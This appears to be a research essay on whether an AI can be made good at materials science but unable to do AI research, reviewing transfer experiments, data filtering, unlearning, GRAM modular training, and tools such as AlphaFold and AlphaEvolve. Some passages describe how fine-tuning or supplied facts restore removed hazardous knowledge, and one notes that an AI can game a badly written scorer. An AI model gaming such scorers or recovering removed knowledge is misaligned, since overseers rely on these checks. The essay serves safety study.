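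One explanation is that research judgment is a single ability that models lack in every field. If so, improving a materials AI's judgment would also make it better at AI research. But the way developers train models could produce the same pattern. A program can check a proof or time a training run, but nobody can quickly score whether a research question was worth asking. Models would then get little practice at choosing questions in any field, even if each field required a separate skill.

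The fact that models are weak at both skills is therefore weak evidence that the two depend on the same ability. A more informative test would be to improve a model's judgment in biology alone and see whether its judgment in AI research also improved.

The weakness probably holds back science more than AI research, so it may still be bad news for the materials team. An AI researcher with mediocre judgment can try many small changes and keep those that raise the score, but this is much harder when each attempt requires a laboratory experiment. A model might therefore become useful for improving AI well before it could invent a new class of materials.

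### What sample of models could show

In a school where each pupil has studied physics for as long as French, marks in the two subjects would rise together across the whole school, because older pupils have had more lessons in both. That correlation wouldn't show that anyone needs French to do physics.

The models in these studies are like pupils who have all taken both subjects. Their developers trained them on huge collections of text that include both science and AI research, and usually improved both skills from one version to the next. Krakauer names shared training data as a possible reason for the correlations. Adjusting for release date helps, as comparing pupils in the same year would, but the models have still all been trained on both subjects. Even a high correlation in such a sample cannot show that one skill requires the other.

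The samples also include only language models. A program that predicts protein structures can be excellent at one scientific task and unable to do any AI research, but it doesn't appear in the data because it can't be run on most of the benchmarks.

A better sample would have four groups of models with the same size and training compute. One group would train on text about both science and AI research, one on science but not AI research, one on AI research but not science, and one on neither. Developers would replace the omitted text with the same amount of unrelated text, and train several models in each group, since training runs can differ by chance.

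The group trained on science alone would matter most. If it did nearly as well at AI research as the group trained on both, models that become good at science would probably become good at AI research too. If it did no better than the group trained on neither, the two skills would be separate at that level of ability. Every model could then spend a week with the same textbooks and a small computing cluster before a second test, which would show whether the science models could soon learn to do AI research.

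The models would also have to be good enough to do frontier science, because skills that are separate in a weak model might be linked in a strong one. That would mean training many models near the size of the best current ones, which no company has an obvious commercial reason to pay for. Researchers can more easily afford to train a smaller model with one field left out.

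## Training experiments that add or remove a field of knowledge

Changing what a model is trained on tests the link between scientific ability and AI research ability more directly than benchmark scores do. Researchers can train a model further in a single field and see what else improves, or leave a field out from the start and see what else gets worse.

### Training in one field and testing in another

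Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, further trained a pretrained model with 14 billion weights using only mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones that ended in the right answer. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
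|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies got better at graduate-level science, although neither had practiced it. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also gained 11 points in programming. The imitating copy lost 8 points in programming and 27 at following instructions, so the training had probably just damaged the model. Its scores are therefore weak evidence that a materials team could get a model with more skill in science and less in programming, which AI research needs.

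Huan and colleagues also found that the words whose probabilities changed most after reinforcement learning were largely connecting words, such as "but" and "so". This suggests that the copy had mostly learned habits of reasoning, such as stopping to doubt a step, which would help in any field where answers are right or wrong.

Some of the gains may come only from learning to answer in the expected form. A model fresh from pretraining often loses marks for not doing so, and almost any further training can fix that. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by continuing each training run until accuracy leveled off. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on one field at a time, with 3,000 examples from each of six fields: mathematics, programming,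 science, logic puzzles, tables, and predicting what a program will do without running it.

Mathematics, programming and science improved even when the model trained on something else. The other three mostly improved only when the model trained on them. Cheng's group suspects this is because the model had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and training on other kinds of reasoning may have helped it use that knowledge. That would be a problem for the materials team, because the web also has many papers and a lot of code about machine learning. Training a model in science could help it use that knowledge too, making it better at AI research.

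Transfer was much weaker on hard tasks, though. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on a full mix of mathematics problems and another on only the harder ones. The model trained on harder problems scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for the full mix, but it scored 73.1% on a basic programming test, compared with 82.3%. Scores on a harder programming test barely differed. Improving a leading language model is surely more like the hard tasks than the easy ones.

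None of these tests involved planning research. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the materials team's problem. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, with a checklist of what a good plan should contain. The model being trained then wrote a plan for each goal without seeing the checklist, and a frozen copy of the model, made before training, graded the plan against the checklist. The researchers trained separate copies on medicine, on machine learning, and on a mixture of quantitative subjects.

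The copy trained on medical research wrote machine-learning plans that scored 15% higher, in relative terms, than the original model's. This suggests that some research judgment is shared between fields. For example, a planner who learns to look for confounding factors in medicine can also look for them in machine learning.

But nobody carried out the plans, and three other language models graded them. Goel and colleagues compared these graders with human experts on the machine-learning plans and found agreement of only 0.297, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts preferred plans from the copy trained on machine learning 70% of the time, but they never saw any from the medical copy. Goel's group also thinks the training may mainly have brought out planning ability that the model already had.

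Anthropic gave broadly trained models the narrow scientific task of predicting whether a modified adeno-associated virus would still assemble its outer shell. Some gene therapies use these viruses to carry genes into cells, and their designers need to know which modifications will work. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include Mythos 5, beat specialized protein models by reasoning about the biology, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task.

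Although shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, the result gives the materials team a reason to start from a general model instead of building a narrow one. But it doesn't show which parts of the general training mattered. Papers about neural networks may have contributed nothing to the predictions, and the only way to find out would be to train a similar model without them.

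### Leaving a subject out

*Data filtering* means leaving text on a chosen subject out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology that could help somebody make a biological weapon. It used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on that biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. In a looser version, a small model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

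The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, with other text replacing what was filtered out. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed biology, and the group saw no loss on unrelated tests. The group then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. That is a lot of text for somebody working alone, but it is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a well-funded developer could fine-tune on much more.

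Filtering gave much less protection when somebody put the missing facts in the prompt, for example through a search tool, because the models could still read and use facts they hadn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text helped protect against this. Nothing they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied facts.

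The materials team also needs to know whether filtering can remove one field without losing a neighboring one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They tested filtering whole documents and filtering individual tokens, which can remove the medical sentences from an article and keep the rest. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

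The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at multiple-choice questions in biology and other subjects. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. This is good evidence that a developer can remove one field of knowledge and keep a closely related one, at least when the removed field consists largely of facts that a model can't deduce from the other.

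How long such ignorance lasts depends heavily on how it is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medicine from models with up to a billion weights, then fine-tuned them on medical papers. After filtering alone, the largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but that experiment tested answers to questions, while *DETER* tested text prediction. A model can probably learn how medical papers are written much faster than it can learn medicine.

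Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. The model's answers to biology questions were somewhat worse than with filtering alone. Suppression in a materials AI could similarly damage its statistics or programming.

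### Why unlearning is easier to undo

Filtering requires a new pretraining run, which is extremely expensive for a leading model. *Unlearning* is cheaper because it starts with a finished model and trains it further until it seems to have lost a chosen piece of knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. Unlearning often only suppresses it, because small changes to the weights can keep the knowledge out of the model's answers while leaving most of it in the weights. A little fine-tuning then makes the knowledge accessible again.

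Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. When Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to their largest filtered model, the number of tokens needed to restore its medical predictions rose only from 100,000 to 150,000. A team that wants an AI unable to do AI research therefore can't expect much from deleting the subject from an existing frontier model.

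### GRAM

Another drawback of filtering is that each training run produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A company that wants to offer virology to approved laboratories and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to get both versions from one run. They did the work at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, uses *gradient routing*, which steers what a model learns from chosen data into one removable part of its weights.

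In their model with 800 million weights, it works like this:

1. Before training, the group adds a small set of extra neurons for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. Each set, or module, is a tenth as wide as the layer's ordinary block of neurons.
2. On general text, the general weights learn as usual. One time in five, a randomly chosen module is switched on as well, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
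3. On virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn from it only about half the time. Otherwise they stay frozen.
4. After training, the group deletes the virology module from any version that shouldn't know virology.

Each of these layers computes

*y* = *E*₀(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*)

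where *E*₀ is the general block, *E*₁ to *E*₄ are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 16 possible configurations. Freezing the general weights more often would separate the subjects more cleanly, but at some cost to how well the model learns them.

The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized or private code. The model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. Roland and colleagues compared five configurations with five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much compute to train.

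The scores compare each configuration with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.5 on a subject means the configuration predicts that subject's text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training, and a score of 1 means it matches the ordinary model at the end. In a preliminary test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. A removed subject never scores close to zero, because a model that has never seen such a story can still predict much of it from knowing English.

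On the four real subjects, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. The group then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. The GRAM and filtered models both resisted this retraining well, but the model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to make uninformative predictions about the subject, regained nearly the ordinary model's performance on it.

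The group repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and larger models with virology removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms, even with the module deleted. This matters to a team that wants to keep an AI below a fixed level of ability, because a very large materials AI without its AI research module might still be better at AI research than a small model that had studied the subject.

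GRAM was clearly better than filtering at removing knowledge when labels were missing. When the group labeled only half of the training data, the model scored 0.60 on removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This is probably because the virology module, once specialized, also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology text. Labels for AI research would certainly be incomplete, since the subject appears in texts as varied as chip manuals and biology papers.

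The results are still a long way from showing what would happen in a frontier model. Roland and colleagues measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks. They also don't know whether the separation lasts through later instruction training and reinforcement learning, and nearly all useful models go through both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. The ability to do AI research seems likely to be one of these.

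### What removing AI research would involve

A team that wanted to filter out AI research would have to sort its training text roughly as follows:

| Text | Remove it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and courses on training language models | Yes | Little, since materials science rarely needs them |
| Code and manuals for neural-network software | Yes | Scientists use the same software to train fast simulators |
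| Materials papers that include a neural network | Only the passages on training it | The filter has to work within documents |
| Guides to programming graphics processors | Unclear | Large simulations need them too |
| Calculus, statistics, optimization and general programming | No | Together they are most of the background for AI research |

Removing text about machine learning from an AI's training data would leave very similar material on optimization in other fields. To find the stable form of a crystal, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly in the direction of its force, and repeats until the forces almost vanish. This lowers the crystal's energy. Training a neural network follows the same procedure, with weights in place of atomic positions and prediction error in place of energy. A materials AI has to understand the crystal calculation thoroughly,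 so it would need only a hint to work out how to train a neural network.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The narrow filter drops only biology articles, while the broad one also drops medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. A method related to GRAM balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than either filter did. If the team filtered this broadly to keep out AI research, it would have to remove statistics and much of programming, which the materials AI needs to do its job.

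The subjects in these experiments consist mostly of facts that a model either has read or hasn't. AI research has many such facts too, such as which settings work for a very large training run, and filtering should remove them well. But much of the skill in AI research is in writing programs, designing fair comparisons and finding out why a run failed, and a model can learn these skills from other subjects. Of GRAM's four subjects, Lisp is the most similar to these skills. A model that has lost Lisp but kept other programming languages will predict Lisp code badly, but it might still write passable Lisp after reading a short manual, which a test of text prediction wouldn't reveal.

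### Rebuilding the missing knowledge or reading it

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that deleting knowledge from training data keeps a model from acquiring it. In one experiment, a language model was trained on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model inferred that it was Paris, although no training document identified the city, and used this to answer other questions. A filtered collection would similarly still contain hints about neural networks, in statistics papers, news reports and the reference lists of chemistry articles.

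*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues more generally that unlearning a dangerous subject can't help if the model's harmless knowledge is enough to work out the dangerous part. Unlearning can at best match never training on the subject, and a model that has never read about bombs may still know all the chemistry needed to build one.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one test of how well a language model can rebuild a field. The researchers trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when no digital computers existed. They then gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved some problems when allowed 100 attempts at each, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to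 an example. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. This is encouraging for filtering, since even example programs in the prompt didn't make up for a missing field. But talkie is a weak model by current standards, and it also lacked the knowledge surrounding programming. The materials AI would be much better at reasoning and would still know how to program. The pre-1931 models also slowly improved at Python as they got larger.

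Text also leaked through the talkie project's filter. It was supposed to remove everything written after 1930, but the model could still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Filtering by date is much easier than deciding whether a passage about fitting a curve counts as AI research.

A model that lacks knowledge of AI research could regain it more easily by reading than by working it out again. Free textbooks explain how to train neural networks, and an AI that can use unfamiliar physics papers can presumably use those. Its operators could keep it off the internet and supply only approved papers, but many materials science papers describe how a neural network was trained. When a reader on LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful for models that can look up or work out what they lack, Roland and colleagues replied that it would. A developer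 who runs the model can monitor its prompts, and a model that has to read millions of tokens about a subject uses compute that a model trained on the subject wouldn't need.

That seems right, but it means filtering would delay the AI from doing AI research rather than prevent it. The AI would have to study the field first, which would give its operators a chance to notice. This helps somewhat if they are watching, but very little if an engineer at another company has the weights.

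Filtering might also reduce how much training in science improves a model's ability to do AI research. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning in one field did little to improve performance in subjects that were rare in the model's pretraining data. If their explanation is right, practice in materials science would improve AI research skills less in a model that had never read about AI research. But the practice would have to exclude training neural networks, or the model would learn AI research from it.

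### An experiment on AI research itself

No published experiment seems to have removed knowledge of AI research from a model and then tested how well the model does science. Such an experiment would take much less compute with GRAM. A single training run with one module for materials science and another for AI research would produce all four models for the comparison outlined earlier, with both subjects, either one alone, or neither. The experimenters could also train a few models on filtered data to check that the modules held the knowledge.

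They would then give all four models materials problems that don't require a neural network, and AI research tasks such as making a small training run faster. They would test the models again with a machine-learning textbook in the prompt, then fine-tune copies on increasing amounts of AI research text and record how much text the copies needed to catch up. They would train separate copies with reinforcement learning on materials problems alone, to see whether those copies also got better at AI research.

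If the model with only materials science caught up after one textbook, filtering would give the team little more than a record that the AI had opened the textbook. If it needed hundreds of millions of tokens to catch up, the team might reasonably rely on it being unable to improve AI during a project of a few months, provided nobody else could retrain it.

Model size would still be the main obstacle. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, and a model with a billion weights can't do useful AI research, whatever data it was trained on. Early versions of the experiment would have to use simpler tasks, such as predicting which of two training settings will work better.

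The experimenters would also need to train models of several sizes, because existing results conflict on whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones of the same size, which suggests that filtering will work better at the frontier. But larger models are also better at working things out from very little information, as the slow improvement in Python suggests. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for a subject as close to ordinary mathematics and programming as AI research.

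## Scientific systems in use, and what they have done for AI

A team that wants an AI to do science but not AI research might start by copying existing systems that fit this description. Several programs have made scientific advances but cannot improve AI, because each takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output.

### Proteins and crystals

The best-known system is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence, along with similar sequences from other species, to predict the position of every atom, and it estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The similar sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve.

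In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Google DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold accepts only sequences, so an engineer couldn't ask it for a better training method. That limit is about as firm as a team could want. But people did most of the research around AlphaFold. Experimenters worked out the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from over about fifty years, and biologists still decide which protein matters for a disease and test what the predicted shape suggests.

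GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, searches for stable crystals. One program proposes candidates, often by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts each candidate's energy. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations check the most promising ones, and the results become new training data. Over several rounds, the share of the network's selections that passed the DFT check rose from under 6% to over 80%. The project found 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with previously recorded crystals, and 381,000 of them still looked stable when also compared with each other.

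Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Others were probably not separate compounds. In many real crystals, two similar metals occupy the same sites at random, but a DFT calculation must assign each atom to a specific site, so one disordered material can appear in the list as several new, ordered ones. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. This is good evidence that the predictions are often right, but it doesn't show that they lead to useful materials.

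Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, works in the opposite direction, taking a desired property, such as stiffness or magnetism, and returning a crystal that should have it. The researchers requested a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of the suggestions and measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the material was a disordered compound first reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. In both crystal projects, people chose what to look for and which candidates to make, and other chemists worked out what was missing from the calculations.

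By 2026, a broader AI system was improving specialized tools. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a year of results from a system that uses Gemini, Google's language model, to write and improve programs. The system improved DeepConsensus, a network that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, which now finds a workable plan for over 88% of problems, up from 14%. General models also beat specialized tools at some tasks, as in Anthropic's virus-shell test, so a team that uses only narrow tools may do worse science.

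### Whether narrow tools could be enough

Narrow tools can accomplish a lot in combination. Biologists often use three networks in a row to design a protein that binds a chosen target. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates a backbone that fits the target. ProteinMPNN chooses amino acids likely to fold into that backbone. AlphaFold then predicts the shape from the sequence alone, and a script discards designs whose predicted shape doesn't match the intended one. In the 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, 19% of the designs tested in the laboratory bound their targets.

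None of these networks plans anything. The biologists knew which steps to take and in what order, and there was plenty of data for each step. If a team could find a pivotal act with the same structure, it probably wouldn't need a general planner, and most of the worry about self-improvement would disappear.

Nanotechnology doesn't seem to have that structure. There is no collection of 170,000 working molecular machines to learn from, and nobody knows the steps that lead to one. Somebody has to decide what to build first, notice when an approach is failing, and think of another. Drexler's specialized services could do this only for the kinds of design their builders foresaw.

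If people did the planning, the combined system would be no better at AI research than they already were. That is an advantage, but the project could move only as fast as they came up with ideas. Most teams would be tempted to put a language model in charge of the tools instead. The system would then have whatever ability at AI research the model had, and AlphaFold's inability to do such research would not limit it.

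### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve has made advances in both science and AI development. Google DeepMind introduced it in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to a method of computing on encrypted data, describes its procedure roughly as follows:

1. A person writes instructions, a first program that may solve the problem badly, and a scorer, which is a separate program that measures how good a solution is.
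2. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scorer runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

The database also keeps programs that vary, for example in length and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, where the language model supplies mutations and the scores determine which programs survive.

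The person's part can be harder than it looks. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months refining their problems and often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the first results. If the scorer is badly written, an AI can game it and get a high score without producing anything useful.

Some of AlphaEvolve's main results are:

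| Field | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, down from 49 |
| Mathematics | Fit spheres around an equal sphere in 11 dimensions | 593 spheres, up from 592 |
| Physics | Simulate molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor | Circuits with 10 times less error |
| Chemistry and AI | Train and run neural networks that predict atomic forces | About 4 times faster |
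| AI development | Speed up one calculation in Gemini's training | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
| AI development | Train a large language-model-style network at the payments company Klarna | Twice as fast, with better quality |
| Computing | Schedule jobs in Google's data centers | 0.7% of worldwide compute recovered |
| Chips | Simplify a circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs) | Google built it into the next generation |

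In its first announcement, Google DeepMind also reported testing AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. By May 2026, it had also improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and for the traveling salesman problem, and had helped mathematicians, including Terence Tao, solve problems posed by Paul Erdős.

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, but AI developers rarely use methods like the one in the matrix result, which require extra additions and move more data around. To multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, the ordinary method needs 64 multiplications, a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49, and the new method needs 48. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the new method would save about 12% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's.

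AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by finding a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. This made the calculation 23% faster but cut training time by only 1%, so the calculation must have taken up about 5% of the total. The gain in the data centers is also modest, equivalent to adding seven machines to every thousand, though Google Cloud says it is continuous.

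These percentages may understate how useful the system is. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It has also become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Still, a company can't add up successes of this kind, because each applies to a different part of the work.

The same procedure produced all these results. A person can switch AlphaEvolve from packing spheres to speeding up Gemini by changing the instructions, the starting program and the scorer. The materials team could allow only scorers for materials problems, but that would restrict how the system is used without making it any worse at AI development.

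The rule would also be hard to write. The neural networks in the table that predict atomic forces belong to Schrödinger, a company that makes software for chemistry and materials science. Faster networks let its customers screen candidate molecules in days instead of months, so any materials team would want them. Making a neural network train four times faster is AI research by almost any definition, but a scorer that measured the speed of Schrödinger's networks would look legitimate on a list of materials problems.

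AlphaEvolve needs an automatic scorer, so its record doesn't cover science that depends on new hypotheses or laboratory work. It suits AI development at least as well as it suits science, because a computer can score much of the work in AI development.

### Chips and materials

An AI with no machine learning ability can also advance AI development by improving hardware. Google's AlphaChip, for example, can't write training code, but given the blocks of a circuit and the connections between them, it returns a position for each block on the chip. Google has used it on several generations of its AI chip, the TPU, and reported that its layouts for one generation needed 6.2% less wire than those of human experts. Other researchers have disputed how well it compares with good conventional software.

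Materials science could contribute in the same way. For example, Discovered Materials' benchmark includes electrical insulators that carry heat, which could keep chips cooler and so let them run faster. Substrate, a company that works on chip manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to get a several-fold speedup in its simulations of how light prints a circuit onto silicon.

Suppose the materials AI designs an insulator that lets every AI chip run 10% faster. If AI developers' compute would otherwise double each year, the insulator adds the equivalent of about seven weeks of growth. That isn't much for one invention, and a team could reasonably accept it for the sake of the science. A much better transistor would speed up AI more, and that would be harder to justify.

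In "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots help build more factories. Progress could continue through hardware even if software improvements alone had diminishing returns.

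They expect the software loop to be the fastest and chip production the slowest. A developer can use a faster training program the day it is ready, and even a large training run lasts only a few months. A new chip usually takes years to design and then about three months to manufacture. Building a chip factory takes longer still. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

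A new way of making chips can take decades to develop. Researchers worked on printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light in the 1980s and 1990s, but the method didn't reach volume production until around 2019. Better AI would presumably shorten some of this work, especially the design, but people or robots would still have to build and test the machines.

The hardware route is nearly harmless for a materials AI that has six months to carry out a pivotal act, because the project would end before anyone could manufacture the chips. It matters much more if a company keeps an AI working on semiconductors for ten years.

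### OpenAI's pretraining record

Most of AlphaEvolve's published gains are small improvements to particular programs. In late 2026, two large AI companies let outsiders see figures on their overall progress.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first set in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that pretraining is the source of most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mainly put it to use. The measure is the models' *loss*, or log-perplexity, on code from OpenAI that they hadn't trained on. Loss is the average next-token penalty, which pretraining reduces, and lower is better.

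GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When a model reached about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss is a logarithm, so 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

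The exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of about 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the code sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect comparisons with the oldest models. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole acceleration, since it happened long after that change.

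The figures show that OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly, but not that AI caused the improvement. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research and a large amount of unused compute took effect almost at once. If that is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a decline driven by AI research should continue or get faster.

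Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That could help separate these explanations by showing how much of OpenAI's progress came from using more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. OpenAI's improvement could likewise come largely from better training text, and its chart can't show whether people or AI systems selected that text.

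Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. He also warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

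Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models with public weights and the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best public models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A limit on loss would therefore leave developers a lot of room to improve AI, including AI that does AI research.

The broader measures haven't sped up along with the improvement in OpenAI's loss, which is a little surprising. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and METR's index shows no change in trend either. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. That would explain why the loss and the scores improved at different times,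 but METR presents it only as a possibility.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has looked more directly at whether AI is speeding up AI research. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

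This is the best available evidence that general models are already speeding up AI development as a whole. It goes further than the Mythos 5 system card, where Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace. The two judgments may not conflict, because METR's figure covers tasks with clear answers and includes causes other than AI.

The estimate is quite uncertain, though, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's staff saw that evidence, so the conclusion doesn't rest only on Anthropic's word, but outsiders can't check how METR reached it.

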